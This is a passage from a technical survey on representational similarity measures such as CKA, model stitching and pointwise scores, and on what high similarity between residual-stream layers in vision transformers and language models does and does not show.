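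Differences in function can also lie in directions with too little variance to affect the score. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, removed the principal components with the least variance from a site's activations. Davari and colleagues report that the change did not show up in CKA even when it made linear classifiers substantially less accurate. For example, if a site has ten directions of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 1, removing the hundred small directions halves the total variance, but the formula for CKA still gives a score of 0.95 with the original. The score would be the same with unlimited inputs, so correcting for a small number of inputs would not help.

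Another example comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) cites an observation by Mirzadeh and co-workers that CKA can stay constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks falls drastically. A constant CKA score therefore does not show that the network has retained those tasks.

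Choosing a different measure does not remove the problem. No measure performs best on all six tests in ReSi, the benchmark that Islam and colleagues used.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests function more directly. It feeds one network's early activations through a small adapter into another network's later layers, while both networks keep their original weights. If the stitched network classifies well, the first network's activations contain the information the second network's later layers need, in a form the adapter can convert.

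Csiszárik and colleagues tried this with pairs of convolutional networks that had the same design but different starting weights. Their adapter was an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, applied in the same way at every position in the image. They found the map in two ways. In one, they minimized the squared error between the first network's mapped activations and the second network's activations. In the other, they trained the map to make the stitched network's outputs match the second network's.

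The second method worked much better. In a 20-layer residual network, it restored nearly all the accuracy at most layers, and its worst result, after the first convolutional layer, was 80% of the second network's accuracy. Minimising the squared error in the activations worked fairly well at many layers but failed completely at several. The closest geometric match was therefore not always the best functional match. One likely reason is that squared error gives little weight to small directions that the later layers may depend on. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that the size of a principal component did not directly reflect how much useful information it carried, and that CKA scores could differ among stitched networks that performed well.

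To show that two sites are functionally equivalent, stitching has to work in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Testing both directions matters particularly for two layers of the same network, because the layers between them already turn the earlier activations into the later ones, so a flexible enough adapter can always succeed in the forward direction. The reverse direction tests whether the later layer still has the information that the earlier one had. When they stitched thousands of pairs of layers, many pairs worked about equally well in both directions, but many others worked much better in one.

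### Duplicate units and irrelevant activity

Large networks often contain units that do nearly the same thing, and this alone can make CKA very low. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, constructed a pair of networks that compute exactly the same function from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second. The other has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so the next layer receives the same values. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is

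2M / (M² + 1)

which gives 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. As M grows, the score approaches 0, although an invertible linear map can turn one layer into the other. Multiplying a unit by 10 has the same effect on CKA as making a hundred copies of it, which is why the example at the start of this section also scored 0.02.

Yamins and Nayebi propose a correction called canonical CKA. One version groups units that compute the same feature, removes differences in scale, drops units that are redundant for the computation, and weights the remaining features equally. Both networks in the example reduce to the same two features, so their score becomes 1. More generally, they prove that canonical CKA is 1 if a linear map exactly relates the two networks at neighbouring layers and the task makes real use of each unit's nonlinearity. The score approaches 1 as errors in the linear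 match shrink to zero.

It is unclear how closely trained networks meet these conditions. The proof requires each network's essential features to be identifiable, which is easier in a small network without redundant units than in a large one. In a transformer, the alignment of individual units applies to the hidden units of the feed-forward steps but not to the residual stream, whose individual columns have no special role. A related result covers the attention heads.

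Yamins and Nayebi also predict that, among networks trained well on a hard task, linear regression should track behaviour better than uncorrected CKA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but their study included many networks with random filters and low performance. Yamins and Nayebi argue that their theory does not cover such networks, so their prediction still needs to be tested on networks that all perform well.

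Irrelevant activity can also hide agreement. The earlier result that strong noise can suppress CKA came from *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, which trained networks to solve tasks differently from a reference network. If the training had penalised high CKA, a network could have lowered its CKA by copying the reference solution and adding a lot of activity unrelated to the task. Linear regression could still have recovered the reference activations perfectly from that network's activations, so the training penalised this kind of linear prediction instead. The resulting networks solved the tasks with different internal dynamics.

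### When high similarity does guarantee shared function

Almudévar and Ortega argue that sufficient representational similarity does imply functional similarity. Their theory concerns usable information, which is information that a reader with limited abilities can extract. The researcher chooses a family of maps that the reader may use, such as linear maps. Two sites are representationally similar under that family if its maps can reconstruct each site from the other without loss. They are functionally similar for a task if both support it equally well.

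The proof combines two maps. Suppose a map s turns site 1 into site 2 exactly, and a readout h solves a task from site 2. Applying s and then h solves the same task from site 1. The combined map must also belong to the family, so the theorem requires the family to be closed under composition. Linear maps meet this condition because applying one after another gives another linear map. The result covers every task whose answer depends only on the input.

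Similar function does not establish similar geometry either, because two sites can support the same task and differ in everything else. Functional similarity also depends on how detailed the task is. Almudévar and Ortega compared networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, first on those classes and then on 20 broader groups of them. They found the networks at least as similar on the broad groups as on the 100 classes, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training the adapters.

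The main test covered 58 trained image models and 12,459 comparisons between layers. Representational similarity was the share of one layer's variance that the best map from the other layer could reconstruct. A pair counted as functionally similar if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As reconstruction approached 100%, so did the proportion of functionally similar pairs. Many pairs with poor reconstruction were also functionally similar, as the theory allows.

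This result does not directly support reading a high CKA score as evidence of shared function, because the test used reconstruction rather than CKA. Almudévar and Ortega found that the two measures were closely related, with an R² of 0.937 across pairs of layers. But they compared them only in simple fully connected networks and did not study transformers, and they describe CKA as an empirical stand-in for usable information.

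High reconstruction does not establish similar function either. In the earlier example with three photographs, site A reconstructs site D exactly and D reconstructs 98% of A's variance, but a linear classifier can single out the dog only at A. The proof guarantees success on every task only when reconstruction is exact. The pattern in trained networks is reassuring for the tasks tested, but a task that depends on a direction with little variance can still be an exception.

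Yamins and Nayebi provide a way to connect CKA with reconstruction. If linear CKA is exactly 1, the two centred sites differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, so each reconstructs the other perfectly. For a score c below 1, their bound on the fraction of variance that a linear map fails to reconstruct can be written as

1 − R² ≤ √(2r(1 − c) / D)

where r is at most the combined width of the two sites and D is the effective dimension of the site being reconstructed. For two sites of 512 units with an effective dimension of 50, CKA must be about 0.9998 before the bound guarantees that a linear map can reconstruct 90% of the variance. This is a worst case, and reconstruction will often be better. The bound also applies only to the inputs in the comparison and to linear CKA. With a nonlinear kernel, even a score of 1 need not mean that a linear map relates the sites.

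The theorem is therefore consistent with the counterexamples. Duplicate units, rescaled units and irrelevant activity produce low scores between functionally similar sites, which the theorem permits because high similarity is sufficient but not necessary for similar function. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, CKA is high despite the missing small directions, but reconstruction is not exact, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

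The remaining disagreement is about what counts as function. Almudévar and Ortega consider what a suitable readout could extract from a site, whereas Klabunde and colleagues define functional similarity by what networks actually output. If two networks have the same hidden layer [a, b], but one outputs a and the other outputs b, they are functionally similar in the first sense but not in the second. The difference also matters when pruning language models by deleting layers. Even if CKA between an early and a late layer is exactly 1, the layers between them may rotate the activations into the form that later weights were trained to use, and deleting those layers would remove the rotation.

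## Which inputs, positions and layers enter a score

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same two layers of a network and get scores of 0.71 and 0 if one keeps the positions in an image separate and the other averages over them. A score's footprint is everything it depends on: the inputs, the positions within each input (such as image locations or tokens), and the sites in the network (such as layers).

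### How much of the input can affect a unit

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. In a convolutional network it follows from two numbers per layer: the width k of the filter, and the stride s, which is how many positions the filter moves between one patch and the next. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the field after L layers:

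r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

The sum runs over the layers, and the product of strides is 1 for the first layer. Each layer widens the field by k − 1 positions in its own input, and the product converts those positions into pixels. Three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 give a field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels across. If the first layer has stride 2, neighbouring positions in its output are two pixels apart, so the second and third layers each add 4 pixels instead of 2. The field is then 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels across.

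In a network with skip connections, several paths lead from the input to each unit. If the paths are aligned, the unit's theoretical receptive field is the largest that any path gives. By this calculation, a unit at the end of a 50-layer residual network has a field 483 pixels wide, and one at the end of a 152-layer network has a field 1,507 pixels wide. A typical input image is only 224 pixels wide, so the field covers the whole image well before the last layer.

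Some pixels in a field count more than others, however. Suppose every weight in the three-layer network with stride 1 equals 1. Along one line of pixels, the numbers of paths from each pixel to the unit are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths to the unit and a corner pixel has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence on a unit by how much the unit's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the region where this influence is non-negligible the effective receptive field. For stacks of convolutional layers without nonlinearities, they proved that the influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. With n layers of k × k kernels whose weights are all equal, the curve's standard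 deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Fifty 3 × 3 layers have a theoretical field 101 pixels across, but two standard deviations on either side of the centre span only about 23 pixels. The effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly.

Training can widen the effective field. In a residual network that labelled every part of a street scene, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, while the effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 afterwards. Luo and colleagues also found that skip connections make effective fields smaller. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical field.

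An attention head can draw on any position, so one attention step makes the theoretical receptive field of every position the whole input. The effective receptive field varies from one input to the next because the attention weights do.

Language models that generate text usually have causal attention, which prevents a position from using information from later ones. The activations at position 5 therefore depend only on tokens 1 to 5 in every layer, so two prompts that share their first five tokens have identical activations there. When activations are averaged over 100 token positions, the first token can affect all 100 vectors, while the last can affect only one.

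### Flattening, averaging and single positions

If xᵢ(p) holds the activations for input i at position p, flattening all the positions into one row gives inputs i and j a similarity of

Kᵢⱼ = Σₚ xᵢ(p)·xⱼ(p)

Averaging over P positions first gives a different sum:

Kᵢⱼ = (1/P²) Σₚ Σ_q xᵢ(p)·xⱼ(q)

The flattened version compares each position only with the same position in the other input, while the averaged version compares every position in one input with every position in the other. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) breaks similarity down into pairs of positions in this way to map which regions of two images make them similar. A cat on the left of one photograph and a cat on the right of another may have little in common after flattening but match closely after averaging. *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (2017) describes an averaged feature as indicating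 whether a visual pattern is present on average, regardless of where it is.

Flattening preserves the values at each position but not the layout. CKA ignores the order of columns, so a feature map whose positions are scrambled in the same way for every input still scores 1 with the original. Klabunde and colleagues note that disregarding this spatial information may be undesirable.

The four-input example shows how much the choice between flattening and averaging positions can matter. Let a = (1, 1, −1, −1) be one feature's values at the left of the four images, and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) its values at the right. The flattened site is [a, b], and the averaged site is (a + b)/2 = (1, 0, 0, −1). Suppose a later site has a single unit that computes a − b = (0, 2, −2, 0), as a filter that detects vertical edges might.

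The dot products of a − b with a and b are 4 and −4, whose squares sum to 32. The norms are 5.66 for [a, b] and 8 for a − b, so linear CKA is 32 / (5.66 × 8) = 0.71. If we use the average of a and b instead of [a, b], the dot product with a − b is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, so CKA is 0. The table adds two other possible later sites.

| How the earlier site is recorded | Later site holds a | Later site holds a + b | Later site holds a − b |
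|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions, flattened | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average of the positions | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Left position only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right position only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score of 0 is correct for the averaged site, which gives inputs 2 and 3 the same value although the later site separates them. The later unit is still computed entirely from the earlier layer's two positions, so the score doesn't show that the layers have nothing in common. The flattened score is nonzero, but it is the same for all three later sites, so it doesn't show which positions matter or how they combine.

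In practice, computational limits often determine how many positions enter a score. A convolutional feature map of 112 × 112 positions has more than 10,000 values per channel. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) therefore averages feature maps down to a 7 × 7 grid in one of its tests and then flattens them. When it compares a feature map with a layer that has no positions, it averages the feature map over all positions. A single similarity map can thus contain some scores computed from 7 × 7 grids and others computed from averages over all positions.

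Researchers can also give every position its own row, as Kornblith and colleagues did when they compared transformer layers on 75,804 tokens. The Gram matrix then describes pairs of tokens, whether they come from the same sentence or different ones. A high score across tokens does not necessarily carry over to whole sentences.

### Vision transformers and residual networks

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, combined similarity maps with direct measurements of what each position depends on. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. A model with patches of 32 × 32 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of tokens, plus a class token from which it predicts the label.

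The researchers compared vision transformers of several sizes with residual networks of 50 and 152 layers, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. They estimated debiased CKA on 10,240 images at a time, in batches of 1,024, and averaged over 20 repeats. The results did not change noticeably with smaller batches, fewer images, or images from ImageNet instead of JFT-300M.

The residual networks' similarity maps had clear stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. The vision transformers' maps were much more uniform, and even early and late layers were similar. These maps also had a grid pattern; the researchers had recorded both block outputs and sites inside the blocks, such as the normalisation steps and the feed-forward hidden units.

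Maps between the two designs showed that roughly the first 60 of about 120 sites in the 50-layer residual network resembled only the first quarter of the sites in a vision transformer. The rest of the residual network resembled roughly the next third of the transformer, and the transformer's last layers resembled nothing in the residual network. These fractions depend on which sites are recorded. Each layer of the residual network contributes more than one site to the map, and recording only block outputs could shift the fractions.

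The mismatch may arise because a transformer can combine distant parts of an image in its first layers. To test this, Raghu and colleagues measured the distance over which each head attended, weighting distances by the attention weights and averaging over 5,000 images. In the first layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others attended across the image. In the last layers, all heads attended widely.

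Raghu and colleagues then grouped the heads of the first block from most local to most global and compared each group with the early layers of residual networks. CKA fell steadily as attention distance grew, from roughly 0.6 to below 0.3 in one comparison, judging by their plots. Choosing which heads to record does not alter the network, although they describe the test as interventional. It shows that heads with a wide reach have different features from early convolutional layers, but differences between the heads other than attention distance could contribute to this result.

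The effective receptive fields fit the same explanation. The researchers measured how sensitive the centre position of each layer was to every pixel, averaging over channels and 32 images. In the residual network the fields were small and grew gradually. In the vision transformer they were larger in the early layers and became much more global about halfway through. A residual network therefore needs many layers to gather information from an area that a transformer can cover in a few. This would explain why many of its layers match only a few of the transformer's. The similarity maps alone could not have distinguished this from other explanations, such as the transformer simply changing its representation faster.

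In the transformer, the receptive fields also depended on where in a block the researcher recorded. After the skip connection added a block's input back in, each position depended strongly on its own patch. Before that addition, the output of the later attention steps depended much less on that patch and drew on the whole image. The transformer can therefore look less local when the researcher records the update instead of the running sum at the same depth. In the residual network, the fields were generally similar before and after the addition.

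To see how skip connections affected the maps, Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with the skip connections removed from one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. They also compared the size of what the skip connection carried with the size of what each step added. In the first half of the network, the class token passed through almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed a lot, and in the second half this was reversed. A similarity map computed from the class token could therefore show rapid change at depths where a map computed from the patch tokens shows almost none.

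### Comparing one token with one patch

CKA between whole layers does not show whether a late token still represents its own part of the image. Raghu and colleagues tested this by computing CKA between a single token in the last block and the pixels of each patch. In vision transformers, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge were similar to edge patches in general. For the residual network, they treated all the channels at one location as a token. These tokens were similar to patches across a broad area, although tokens in earlier layers were better localised.

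Much of this difference came from how the models produce a label. A residual network averages over all positions before classifying, so training pushes every position to represent the image as a whole. When the researchers trained a vision transformer to classify from an average instead of a class token, its late tokens also became much less localised, so the transformer architecture alone does not guarantee localisation.

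Linear classifiers supported this reading. The researchers trained one on each token separately, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. Classifiers trained on late tokens from the residual network and the averaging transformer performed well. In the averaging transformer's last layer, a single token worked nearly as well as all the tokens together. Classifiers trained on the standard transformer's patch tokens did poorly, perhaps because those tokens still represented their own patches. A single late position may therefore stand in for the whole layer in the averaging models, but perhaps not in the standard transformer.

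These findings come from 2021 models and depend on the training data. The largest vision transformers did not learn local attention in their early layers when trained only on ImageNet, which has far fewer images than JFT-300M. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) compared the designs again, using models trained on small datasets. For one dataset, the map looked much like the original, but the match between layers varied, and the transformer could need more layers to reach a representation like the residual network's.

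Later work on other vision transformers also found spatial detail in the final layer. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a separate network to rebuild images from the unpooled features of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of image models. The features from a 224-pixel image form a 14 × 14 grid of positions with 768 channels, or 150,528 numbers, which is also the number of colour values in the image. In their examples, the grid of a single channel visibly reproduced the picture. Averaging over positions would leave 768 numbers and no grid. SigLIP2, whose training included tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images, allowed more faithful reconstructions than SigLIP at every resolution they tested.

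### Inputs that a high average hides

A single score also averages over inputs. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduced a measure that gives each input a score of its own. It takes input i's row from each of the two centred Gram matrices, Kᵢ and Lᵢ, and computes the cosine between them:

PNKAᵢ = Kᵢ·Lᵢ / (‖Kᵢ‖ · ‖Lᵢ‖)

The score, pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA), is high if the input relates to all the other inputs in the same way at both sites. In the example with three photographs, where the dog and the truck swapped places between sites A and C, the score is −0.29 for the cat and 0.37 for both the dog and the truck.

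Linear CKA is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights

wᵢ = ‖Kᵢ‖ · ‖Lᵢ‖ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

Suppose two inputs lie in the same direction from the average, but one is ten times further away at both sites. Its rows are ten times longer, so its pointwise score counts a hundred times as much in CKA. This weighting could be how the few dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found produce bright squares in their maps. A plain average of the pointwise scores gives each input the same weight. Kolling and colleagues found that this average usually gives results similar to CKA, but the two can differ when a few inputs have very long rows.

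The researchers applied the pointwise measure to pairs of 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. In the layer just before the output, such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9. Most of the 10,000 test images also had high pointwise scores, but about 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most about the class of these images, and most of them were misclassified. When the researchers distorted a tenth of the test images, those images scored lower than the rest.

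Kolling and colleagues also used the method to compare word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers, before and after treatments meant to remove gender stereotypes from words such as "nurse". The words that changed most were those that refer to gender by definition, such as "waitress", and two of the treatments mainly strengthened the gender information in those words. An overall score would have shown only how much the embeddings changed.

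Low scores have been associated with disagreement in a few kinds of model, and only in the layer before the output. Kolling and colleagues leave comparisons between layers of one network to future work. An input's score depends on the other inputs in the comparison, because its row consists of its similarities to them. Adding a new category of images can therefore change the scores of the images already there.

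### What a comparison of distant sites should disclose

Distant sites are especially likely to depend on different amounts of the input. In a convolutional network, an early position may depend on 7 pixels while the late position above it depends on the whole image, so a low score between them may reflect this difference in coverage as much as a difference in processing. In the 34-layer network described earlier, each position in the last group of blocks also corresponds to an 8 × 8 square of positions in the first. A reader needs to know how the researcher matched the two grids, and ideally the theoretical and effective receptive fields at both sites.

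For a language model, an adequate description might read: "2,000 English encyclopedia paragraphs, each cut to 128 tokens; residual stream after blocks 5 and 20, following the addition and before any normalisation; average over tokens 2 to 128; debiased linear CKA with one row per paragraph." Each detail rules out a different reading. Without "following the addition", for example, the score could refer to the updates that the blocks add to the stream. The description also needs to state that the first token is left out, because its activations can be extremely large in language models.

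The description should also include the source of the inputs, any grouping among them, and the share of inputs with low pointwise scores. If the researcher tried several ways of handling positions, the scores for all of them are worth reporting. In the example with a and b, a reader who saw both the flattened score of 0.71 and the averaged score of 0 could tell that the later site depends on a difference between positions, which neither score could show alone.

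## What high similarity between distant layers means in residual networks

In a transformer, the residual streams after block 24 and after block 32 both include the updates from the first 24 blocks, so they would resemble each other even if the last eight updates were all new. A high CKA score between them is therefore not enough to show that the last eight blocks do little.

### The score that accumulation produces by itself

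A simple model gives the size of this effect. Suppose that all updates have the same covariance matrix Σ over the inputs, that no two updates are correlated, and that the starting embedding is negligible. The covariances of uncorrelated terms add up, so the state after block l has covariance lΣ, and the state after a later block m has covariance mΣ. The two states have only the first l updates in common, so the covariance between them is lΣ. Linear CKA is then

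CKA = ‖lΣ‖² / (‖lΣ‖ · ‖mΣ‖) = l/m

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) derives this result and uses it as a reference for language models. Layers 24 and 32 score 0.75, even though every update is new. The score depends on the ratio of the two depths, not the distance between them. Layers 4 and 8 score 0.5, while layers 28 and 32, also four blocks apart, score 0.875. A similarity map will therefore be brighter among late layers even if late blocks contribute as much as early ones.

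The baseline depends on the assumptions. If the embedding has eight times the covariance of one update, layers 24 and 32 score 32/40, or 0.80. If the last eight updates have twice the variance of the others, the score falls to 24/40, or 0.60. If every block writes to directions that no other block uses, the score is √(l/m) = √(24/32), or 0.87, by the same arithmetic as for a site that keeps only some of another site's units. This last case gives the highest score of the three, even though its updates have no directions in common.

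### Effective depth in sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues condense a whole similarity map into one number, the effective depth. For a model with L layers it is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k blocks apart. Writing out the averages reduces this to 1 divided by the mean of all the cells in the map, including the diagonal. D is 1 if all layers score 1 with each other, and L if they all score 0. Under the l/m baseline, the mean of the map is (L + 1)/(2L), so

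D = 2L/(L + 1)

Effective depth is always below 2. A 32-layer model in which every update is new has an effective depth of 1.94, so a low value does not mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers.

They measured effective depth in sixteen language models with 70 million to 27 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and averaged the activations over the tokens of each passage. In fifteen models, effective depth was below the reference, meaning that their layers were more alike than the reference predicts. The table shows seven of them, with the gap as a percentage of the reference. The last column gives the gap after rescaling every token's activations to the same size, a control explained below.

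| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Gap (%) | Gap, tokens rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 44 | 45 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 41 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32 | 44 |

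A gap alone is not evidence that the updates repeat one another. If every block in a 32-layer model wrote to its own directions, the √(l/m) formula would give an effective depth of about 1.46, almost exactly the value for Llama-3.1-8B.

The gap also depends on the model family and its training. In the OLMo-2 models, the gap was about 40% at the earliest checkpoints measured and stayed there through trillions of training tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, it shrank from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion.

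To find out how much of the similarity comes from the architecture, Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with versions that had random weights. The ratio of effective depth to number of layers differed by at most 0.018, and they conclude that architecture and initialisation largely set the scale of effective depth. But dividing by the number of layers makes the differences look small, and training can change a CKA map a great deal in either direction. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, a difference of 0.018 corresponds to an effective depth of 1.08 with trained weights and 1.51 with random ones, and the average CKA is 0.93 in the trained model and 0.66 in the random one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average CKA is 0.68 with trained weights and 0.90 with random ones.

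Dividing effective depth by the number of layers also affects a correlation that Gahtan and colleagues report within the Qwen3.5 family, where models with a lower ratio did better on two of three benchmarks. The larger models have a lower ratio because they have more layers, even though their effective depth is slightly higher. Gahtan and colleagues do not treat effective depth as a measure of capability.

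### First-token spikes

In many language models, activations at the first token position are far larger than at any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, they peak after layer 2 at about 310 times the usual size, and in Mistral-7B they reach about 200 times. In an average over 512 tokens, a token 310 times as large as each of the others accounts for more than a third of the total magnitude.

If every passage begins with the same special token, causal attention makes the activations at that position identical for all passages. Centering would then remove the spike if the passages were equally long. When their lengths differ, averaging over tokens divides the spike by each passage's length, so the averages still vary along the spike's direction after centering. This variation can dominate CKA at the layers with the spike, much as a single outlying input can. It would make those layers look similar to each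 other and different from the rest.

Gahtan and colleagues tried several controls, including rescaling every token's activations to the same size before averaging, using only the second token position, and removing the leading principal component from each layer. With either rescaling or component removal, all sixteen models were below the reference, including Gemma-3-12b, the one exception in the original measurement. With only the second position, the six-layer Pythia-70M rose above it. The spikes therefore do not account for the high similarity. In Llama-3.1-8B they masked some of it, since rescaling the tokens widened the gap from 24% to 41%.

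### Comparing updates instead of states

A CKA map of residual-stream states shows how the running total changes across layers. To find out whether blocks repeat one another's contributions, researchers can compute CKA between the updates each block adds.

Gahtan and colleagues used measurements of the updates to test explanations for the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reference is 1.94 if all updates are the same size and uncorrelated. Using the measured sizes of the updates and the embedding raises it to about 2.5, further from the measured 1.48. Also including the average similarity between updates lowers it to about 1.06. The same pattern holds for the other fifteen models, and the measured value is always between the last two references. Correlated updates are therefore the main explanation for the gap, although this simple calculation predicts more similarity than the models have.

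The next table gives the average CKA over each map, calculated from the effective depths. It also compares the measured size of an update, relative to the state it is added to, with the relative size expected if all updates were equal in size and uncorrelated. That expected size is 1/√m at block m, and the table shows its average over the blocks.

| Model | Layers | Average CKA, states | Average CKA, updates | Relative update size | Expected size |
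|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The updates are clearly correlated. CKA scores between updates from neighbouring blocks averaged between 0.60 and 0.85. Using uncorrected CKA on 10,000 passages could inflate these scores by as much as 0.34 in the widest of these models, which is too little to account for them.

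Correlated updates can still have different functions, because CKA ignores rotations. Suppose each block writes the same pattern over the inputs into directions orthogonal to those used by earlier blocks. Any two updates then have a CKA of 1, and so do any two states, however far apart. Yet a later block can read one copy and ignore the others, and the heads that wrote the copies may have used information from different tokens. Cosine similarity does depend on direction, so it would be 0 between any two of these updates.

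The update sizes in the table are also relevant to the claim that language models make poor use of their later layers. According to Gahtan and colleagues, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured update sizes in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and found that layers in the second half contribute far less than those in the first. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as updates accumulate. If updates were uncorrelated and equal in size, their size relative to the stream would be 0.5 at block 4 and 0.18 at block 32, which is close to the averages in the table. The decline still has consequences, because each block in these models normalises the stream before reading it, so an update that is small relative to the stream reaches later blocks as a small change. But that small change may determine the answer, so an update's size does not show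 how much its block matters.

Gahtan and colleagues also tested whether the skip path causes the similarity between states. They trained a 12-layer model to predict the characters in Shakespeare's plays and multiplied the signal on the skip path by a constant. With a constant of 0.75, effective depth stayed at about 1.1. With 0.25, it rose to 3.2, but the model learned only how common each character is. Raghu and colleagues found that similarity fell across a vision transformer block without skip connections, which is cleaner evidence because their model still trained.

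### Removing layers that look alike

If layers with similar representations are redundant, deleting some of them should do little harm. Deleting a block keeps its skip connection but removes its update from the residual stream, which changes the input to every later block.

In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued that residual networks behave like collections of much shallower networks. In 2024, Men and co-workers introduced ShortGPT, which ranks the blocks of a language model by Block Influence and deletes those with the lowest scores. Block Influence is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a block's input and its output. The same year, Gromov and co-workers reported that up to half the layers of some models were dispensable if the models were briefly trained further after the deletion.

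Block Influence also has a baseline that falls with depth. If block updates are uncorrelated and equal in size, the cosine between the input and output of block m is √((m − 1)/m). Block Influence is one minus this cosine, so it is 0.13 at block 4 and 0.016 at block 32. Deleting the lowest-scoring blocks would therefore remove late blocks first, even when all blocks contribute equally.

Models tolerate few block deletions without further training. The usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Gahtan and colleagues deleted blocks from eight models in order of Block Influence. No model stayed within 10% of its original perplexity after losing four blocks, and two exceeded that limit after losing just one. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two blocks deleted,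 10.0 with four and 56.1 with eight. When they instead chose blocks by how much each deletion changed the effective depth, deleting two raised its perplexity to 662. They point out that effective depth describes a whole map and is a poor guide to individual layers.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar damage in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*. They deleted seven of the 32 blocks in Llama-3.1-8B using four methods and averaged perplexity over three collections of text. Perplexity rose from 8.5 to more than 2,000 with the worst method and to 42 with the best, which was their own. Their method groups layers by cosine similarity and deletes layers from those groups. The similarity map thus helped to choose among layers, but deleting about a fifth of them still raised perplexity about fivefold. Yun and colleagues note that high similarity does not necessarily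 mean that two layers perform the same function.

### Similar layers that are far apart

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, looked for redundancy between layers that are not neighbours. They counted the pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 in 13 language models. Non-adjacent pairs outnumbered adjacent ones by between 3.6 and 15.9 to 1. But a 36-layer model has 595 non-adjacent pairs and only 35 adjacent ones, so a ratio above 1 is unsurprising. The l/m baseline gives a better comparison:

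| Model | Layers | Similar non-adjacent pairs, measured | Expected from l/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 555 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 376 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 125 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 200 | 172 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 114 | 87 |

Accumulation could account for most of the similar pairs in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B, but SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B have several times more similar pairs than accumulation predicts. Some of these counts may be too high because Usama and Jung used uncorrected CKA on 512 text samples, fewer than the 3,584 units in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

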